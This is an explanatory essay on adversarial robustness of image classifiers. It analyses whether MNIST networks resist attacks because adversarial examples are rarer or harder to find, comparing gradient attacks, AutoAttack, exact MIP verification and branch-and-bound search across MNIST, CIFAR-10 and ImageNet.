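An untargeted attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so every additional class gives it another chance. If each wrong class had an independent 1% chance of being reachable within the perturbation budget, the attack would succeed on 8.6% of images in a dataset with 10 classes, 63% with 100 classes and 99.996% with 1,000. Real classes are not independent, since a perturbation that makes a seal look like an otter may also make it look like a beaver, so the true effect is weaker.

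Attack success depends on how similar the classes are as well as how many there are. CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five. Pan and Zufelt give the example of aquatic mammals, which comprises beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. Photographs of seals and otters can look much alike, so the boundary between the two classes has to pass close to many of them. The boundary between seals and lorries doesn't have to pass as close to photographs of seals, because the two classes look so different.

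Errors between similar classes are also less serious for most purposes. A measure based on the class hierarchy could count an attack as successful only if it moves the prediction outside the correct superclass. For a fixed network and images it originally classified correctly, this stricter measure cannot raise the number of successes, because every class outside the superclass is also a wrong class. If an attack changed the prediction on 54 of 100 such images and 30 of the new predictions stayed in the superclass, the success rate would fall from 54% to 24%.

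The 24% would underestimate vulnerability, however, because an ordinary attack stops at the nearest wrong class, and a more distant class outside the superclass might also be within the budget. A fair test has to aim directly for errors outside the superclass, for instance by maximising the highest logit outside it minus the highest logit inside it. Pan and Zufelt, Kunhardt and colleagues, and Bunzel count all wrong classes equally in their comparisons, so their results cannot show how much of the difference between datasets would remain under such a test.

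A targeted attack must reach a specified class, even if another class is nearer. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results separately for the easiest, random and hardest targets. The hardest target was 1.9 times as far away in ℓ2 distance as the easiest on MNIST, 3.0 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.9 times on ImageNet. The ratio across all ImageNet classes is probably larger, because their sample of 100 classes will usually miss both the nearest and the most distant one.

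The comparison between datasets depends heavily on the target class. When the attack targeted the easiest class, the ℓ2 distance on MNIST was more than four times that on ImageNet, but for the hardest class it was only 1.2 times. For the hardest class, the attack even had to change a larger share of pixels on ImageNet (5.8%) than on MNIST (4.2%). Under the ℓ∞ norm, MNIST remained far more robust for every kind of target, with distances 23 to 33 times those on ImageNet. The number of classes therefore explains part of ImageNet's apparent weakness under ℓ2, but very little of it under ℓ∞.

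Success rates for a random target also depend strongly on the attack. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, FGSM reached a random target on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. The iterative version reached it on 100%, 100% and 99%, respectively. The ImageNet network would look the most robust of the three if tested only with FGSM, although its adversarial examples were the closest to the original images in ℓ∞ distance.

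## Whether simple datasets have fewer adversarial examples or ones that are harder to find

An attack succeeds on an image only if an adversarial example exists within the budget and the search reaches it. Over a set of correctly classified images, the success rate is therefore a product:

success rate = existence share × search share.

The existence share is the proportion of images that have an adversarial example within the budget. The search share is the proportion of those images for which the attack finds one.

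Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of the images in each of two hypothetical datasets. In dataset A, half of the images have an adversarial example, and the attack finds one for 80% of those images (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4). In dataset B, 40% of the images have one, and the attack succeeds on all of them (0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4). A better attack could raise the success rate on A to 50%, so the measured robust accuracy is too high. No attack can do better on B unless the model changes.

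Images that no attack breaks and no proof covers leave both shares uncertain.

### Gradient attacks miss more on defended MNIST networks

The tests that Croce and Hein ran when they introduced AutoAttack give a rough estimate of the search share. The table below shows the number of images each attack broke divided by the number AutoAttack broke. It covers five defences that each have a model for every dataset, at the usual budgets. PGD (without momentum, at its best step size) and APGD both maximised cross-entropy, while Square Attack used no gradient.

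| Training method | MNIST: PGD | MNIST: APGD | MNIST: Square | CIFAR-10: PGD | CIFAR-10: APGD | CIFAR-10: Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 78% | 91% | 99% | 98% | 99% | 79% |
| TRADES | 81% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 94% | 80% |
| Single-step examples | 73% | 88% | 99% | 93% | 94% | 75% |
| MMA | 60% | 72% | 100% | 80% | 82% | 67% |
| Learned attack generator | 52% | 57% | 100% | 93% | 94% | 79% |

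On every defence, PGD finds a smaller share of the known adversarial examples on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Switching from PGD to APGD, with the same loss and number of iterations, adds 6 to 16 percentage points on MNIST but at most 2 on CIFAR-10, so the way the attack moves matters much more on MNIST. The shares PGD and APGD find are probably overestimated, because AutoAttack may have missed some images that have adversarial examples.

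The same difference appears in the loss values. In runs of 1,000 iterations on two defended MNIST models, PGD without momentum reached a significantly lower loss than APGD and also did worse than PGD with momentum. On CIFAR-10, momentum had little effect.

Mądry and colleagues found that repeated PGD runs ended at similar losses on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the curves clustered "especially on CIFAR10". Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. On MNIST, one run of 40 steps lowered accuracy from 98.8% to 93.2%, while 20 runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%, so the longer search found adversarial examples for about 70% more images. On CIFAR-10, they found no settings that did significantly better than 20 steps.

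A low search share can have causes other than a rougher loss surface. AutoAttack broke about 10% of the correctly classified images on the PGD-trained MNIST network, compared with 49% on its CIFAR-10 counterpart. When so few images are vulnerable, many of them may have adversarial examples only just inside the budget, and PGD often misses those.

Square Attack's results suggest that scarcity is not the whole explanation. If MNIST had few adversarial examples, a random search should struggle too, but Square Attack alone broke almost as many MNIST images as the whole ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it was weaker than the gradient attacks for all five defences. Random search benefits from MNIST images having fewer pixels, but the reversal still suggests that the gradients of defended MNIST networks are not very useful for finding adversarial examples.

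### How a network learns to ignore small changes

One possible reason lies in the first layer of the network. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their adversarially trained MNIST network, they found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in that layer. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it no longer combined neighbouring pixels. It computed

max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel value x, with constants α and β. This is a threshold: the output is zero for every pixel value below β/α. The network had learned to make three copies of the digit, each with a different threshold.

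Take a threshold of 0.5, with α = 1, and a budget of 0.3. These three pixels behave differently:

| Original value | Range within the budget | Output over that range | Derivative at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (paper) | 0 to 0.3 | always 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 (edge of a stroke) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 (ink) | 0.7 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 |

The paper pixel is immune to the attack, so thresholding lowers the existence share. The edge pixel affects the search share because raising it above 0.5 would change the output, but its derivative is zero, so a sign step does not move it. A uniformly random start puts it above the threshold with probability 1/3. If an adversarial example required ten such pixels to start above the threshold, about one random start in 59,000 would work.

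A step can also take a pixel below the threshold during a run, and plain PGD then gets no signal to bring it back. APGD can recover the pixel by returning to its best earlier point.

The large MNIST budget adds to the problem. With a threshold of 0.5, a budget of 0.3 is enough to move any pixel between 0.2 and 0.5 to the threshold, even though the derivative at those pixels is zero. With a budget of 8/255, this would be true only of pixels between 0.47 and 0.5. The loss also has more bends within a wider box, so the gradient at the starting point describes the loss over less of the box.

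This mechanism is a plausible but untested explanation for the missed examples. Few MNIST pixels are grey, and a pixel loses its gradient completely only if it is below all three thresholds. Mądry and colleagues built the learned features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image, so thresholds alone did not make a network robust or stop PGD.

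### A search with no distance limit

Without a distance limit, an adversarial example always exists, so the success rate equals the search share. Iwakiri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization*, ran such a test on ordinary MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images from each dataset. Their attacks minimised

10 · (attack objective) + ‖δ‖²,

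where the attack objective falls as the image gets closer to misclassification and ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation.

The attacks had no access to gradients, so they estimated the slope by adding random noise to the current point and measuring how the objective changed. As with averaged gradients, more noise means more smoothing. Two baseline methods kept the noise fixed. The homotopy methods started with heavy smoothing, which removes small dips, and gradually reduced it until they were minimising the original objective. Iwakiri and colleagues' two versions reduced the noise at every step, while an older version, GradOpt, solved the smoothed problem at each noise level before reducing the noise again.

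| Method | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 success |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, two baselines | 67% and 71% | 88% and 85% |
| GradOpt | 84% | 65% |
| New homotopy methods | 96% and 96% | 93% and 92% |

The baselines failed about twice as often on MNIST as on CIFAR-10. When they failed, they typically stayed at a local minimum next to the original image, where the objective fell too slowly to offset the growing distance penalty. For one handwritten 0, a baseline ended at a squared distance of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and the network still classified the image as a 0, while a homotopy method reached a squared distance of 3.9 and the network classified the result as a 2.

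Successful attacks on MNIST also had to move much further from the original image. The average squared distance ranged from 4.25 to 5.16 across methods, compared with 0.05 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10. The square roots give typical distances of about 2.1 to 2.3 on MNIST and 0.2 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

More distant adversarial examples are therefore harder to find, because a local search has more opportunities to stop early. But the new methods succeeded slightly more often on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, so the local minima on MNIST were avoidable. The comparison is imperfect because the MNIST attacks ran for 20,000 iterations and the CIFAR-10 attacks for 10,000, with different step sizes. Attacks that use the true gradient fool ordinary MNIST networks on practically every image, so the search gets stuck partly because of this objective and the estimated gradients.

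### Counting adversarial examples exactly

Exact methods can measure the existence share directly. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, turns the search for an adversarial example into a set of linear constraints plus some yes-or-no variables. Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and z is known to lie between l and u. A variable a, which must be 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

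y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·a,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, these constraints force y to equal z. If a is 0, they force y to be 0. When l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the unit can behave in only one way within the budget, so it doesn't need the variable a. The method therefore spends most of its time tightening l and u. On one MNIST network, trained to make its robustness easier to prove, the method took 3.5 seconds per image at a budget of 0.1, including only 0.08 seconds for the final search.

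For one MNIST classifier, Tjeng and colleagues used a solver to check every test image at this perturbation budget. They found that 4.38% were misclassified or had an adversarial example, and proved the rest robust. They also tested MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for which the solver could not resolve every image. On both datasets, the solver still found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient attack, so the attack missed some that existed.

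The size of the gap can be bounded for one of the MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 0.3. The model classifies 98.38% of clean test images correctly, and its designers proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 93.96%, so between 4.42% and 5.06% of all test images are correctly classified but vulnerable. The best plain PGD attack lowered accuracy to 95.21%. It therefore fooled the model on 3.17% of test images, which is between 63% and 72% of the vulnerable ones. APGD succeeded on between 75% and 86% of the vulnerable images.

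AutoAttack's search share was at least 87% on this model and at least 97% on the small CIFAR-10 network described earlier, whose proven and measured robust accuracies differ by 0.4 points. The true share could be 100% for both.

Marro and Lombardi's exact distances for small networks support the same conclusion. Their attacks overshot the minimum distance by only a few per cent on either dataset, but slightly more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

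### Attacks that search the network's linear pieces

For some images, attacks find no adversarial example, but verifiers cannot prove that none exists. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) presents an attack for these images that searches over which ReLU units are active instead of following the gradient through pixel space.

The method, branch and bound, calculates a lower limit on the correct class's lead over a wrong class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit for the whole box is −0.4. An adversarial example is possible but not certain, so the method splits the problem in two, with a chosen ReLU active in one half and inactive in the other. If the limits for the halves are 0.1 and −0.3, the half with the positive limit cannot contain an adversarial example, and the search continues in the other. Verifiers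 usually explore the tree broadly because they have to rule out every branch. Zhang and colleagues' attack instead quickly searches deep into the branches that seem most likely to contain an adversarial example. It also searches around inputs that almost fooled the network in attacks that need less compute.

In the talk *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang describes testing a new attack on images that no verifier could prove robust and that neither AutoAttack nor 1,000-step PGD with 500 restarts could break. The new attack, which was about ten times as fast as a general-purpose solver, succeeded on some of these images, proving that even a very thorough conventional search can miss adversarial examples. But the images were selected for their difficulty, so the results do not show how often such misses occur on either dataset.

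Later verifiers use the same approach. The verifier in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the network on the inputs that produce its lower bounds, so a failed proof can yield an adversarial example. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) concerns the order in which a verifier explores the branch-and-bound tree.

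None of this provides an exact check for large ImageNet models. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains that larger networks have more ReLUs that could be either active or inactive, so each split resolves less of the problem, and that loose bounds add to the difficulty. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, but many of those were always active or always inactive within the perturbation budget. A standard ImageNet network has millions of units, and many leading models use smooth activation functions, which the exact ReLU constraints do not cover.

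### Whether complex data make the search harder

The opposite view is that adversarial examples are harder to find on complex datasets, because more classes give an attack more wrong directions to follow. The best support for this view comes from ReACG, the conjugate gradient attack. Yamamura and colleagues report that ReACG was particularly effective on ImageNet models and attribute this to its tendency to switch between wrong classes.

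With the margin loss, ReACG lowered robust accuracy more than APGD did on all ten ImageNet models, by 0.46 to 0.96 points. The median difference rose with the number of classes, from 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.46 on CIFAR-100 and 0.78 on ImageNet.

Architecture could explain part of this pattern. Nine of the ten ImageNet models were transformers or ConvNeXt networks, while most of the CIFAR models were residual networks. On CIFAR-100, the two largest gains (0.87 and 0.84 points) came from the only two transformers, and no other model gained more than 0.58. But the one residual network for ImageNet gained 0.72 points, so architecture is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

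ReACG's gains over APGD are also small relative to the number of successful attacks. For every 100 ImageNet images that ReACG broke, APGD broke 95 to 97. The comparison included no MNIST models, so it cannot show whether the search is harder on ImageNet than on MNIST.

Croce and Hein's results suggest that ImageNet and MNIST pose different problems for attackers. APGD with cross-entropy broke 91% as many images as AutoAttack on both their ImageNet model and the PGD-trained MNIST network. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn raised the figure to over 99% on ImageNet but lowered it to 79% on MNIST. The main difficulty on ImageNet was choosing which wrong class to target, and an attacker can fix that with more runs. On MNIST, the attack could fail even when it targeted a class that would have worked.

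### Which explanation fits which models

For undefended networks, the distance to the nearest adversarial example explains the difference between datasets. At the customary budgets, gradient attacks break nearly every image in all three datasets, so the share of images that have an adversarial example and the share for which the attack finds one are both close to 100%. At smaller budgets, attacks succeed less often on MNIST because its adversarial examples are farther away. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed perturbations about 14 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm. Search errors of a few per cent, like those measured on small networks, are too small to explain that gap.

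Defended MNIST networks have fewer vulnerable images than defended CIFAR-10 networks, and gradient attacks find a smaller share of them. The first effect is much larger. On the PGD-trained networks in the first table, plain PGD succeeded on 7.9% of correctly classified MNIST images and 48.6% of CIFAR-10 images. If PGD had found the same share of vulnerable images on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, its MNIST success rate would have risen only to about 10.0%. Harder search therefore accounts for about 2 of the 41 percentage points between the datasets.

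This calculation assumes that AutoAttack found every vulnerable image. The existence shares of these two networks would be equal only if AutoAttack had missed about four in five of the vulnerable MNIST images. On the MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy, it missed at most 13% of the vulnerable images. That proof also shows, without relying on any attack, that a network can have no adversarial examples for more than 93% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3.

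The evidence is weaker for defended ImageNet models. Attacks give a lower bound on the existence share, but there is no comparable upper bound without a useful proof of robustness. The small gains from newer attacks suggest that the search share is high, but the gains would also be small if all of these attacks missed the same images.
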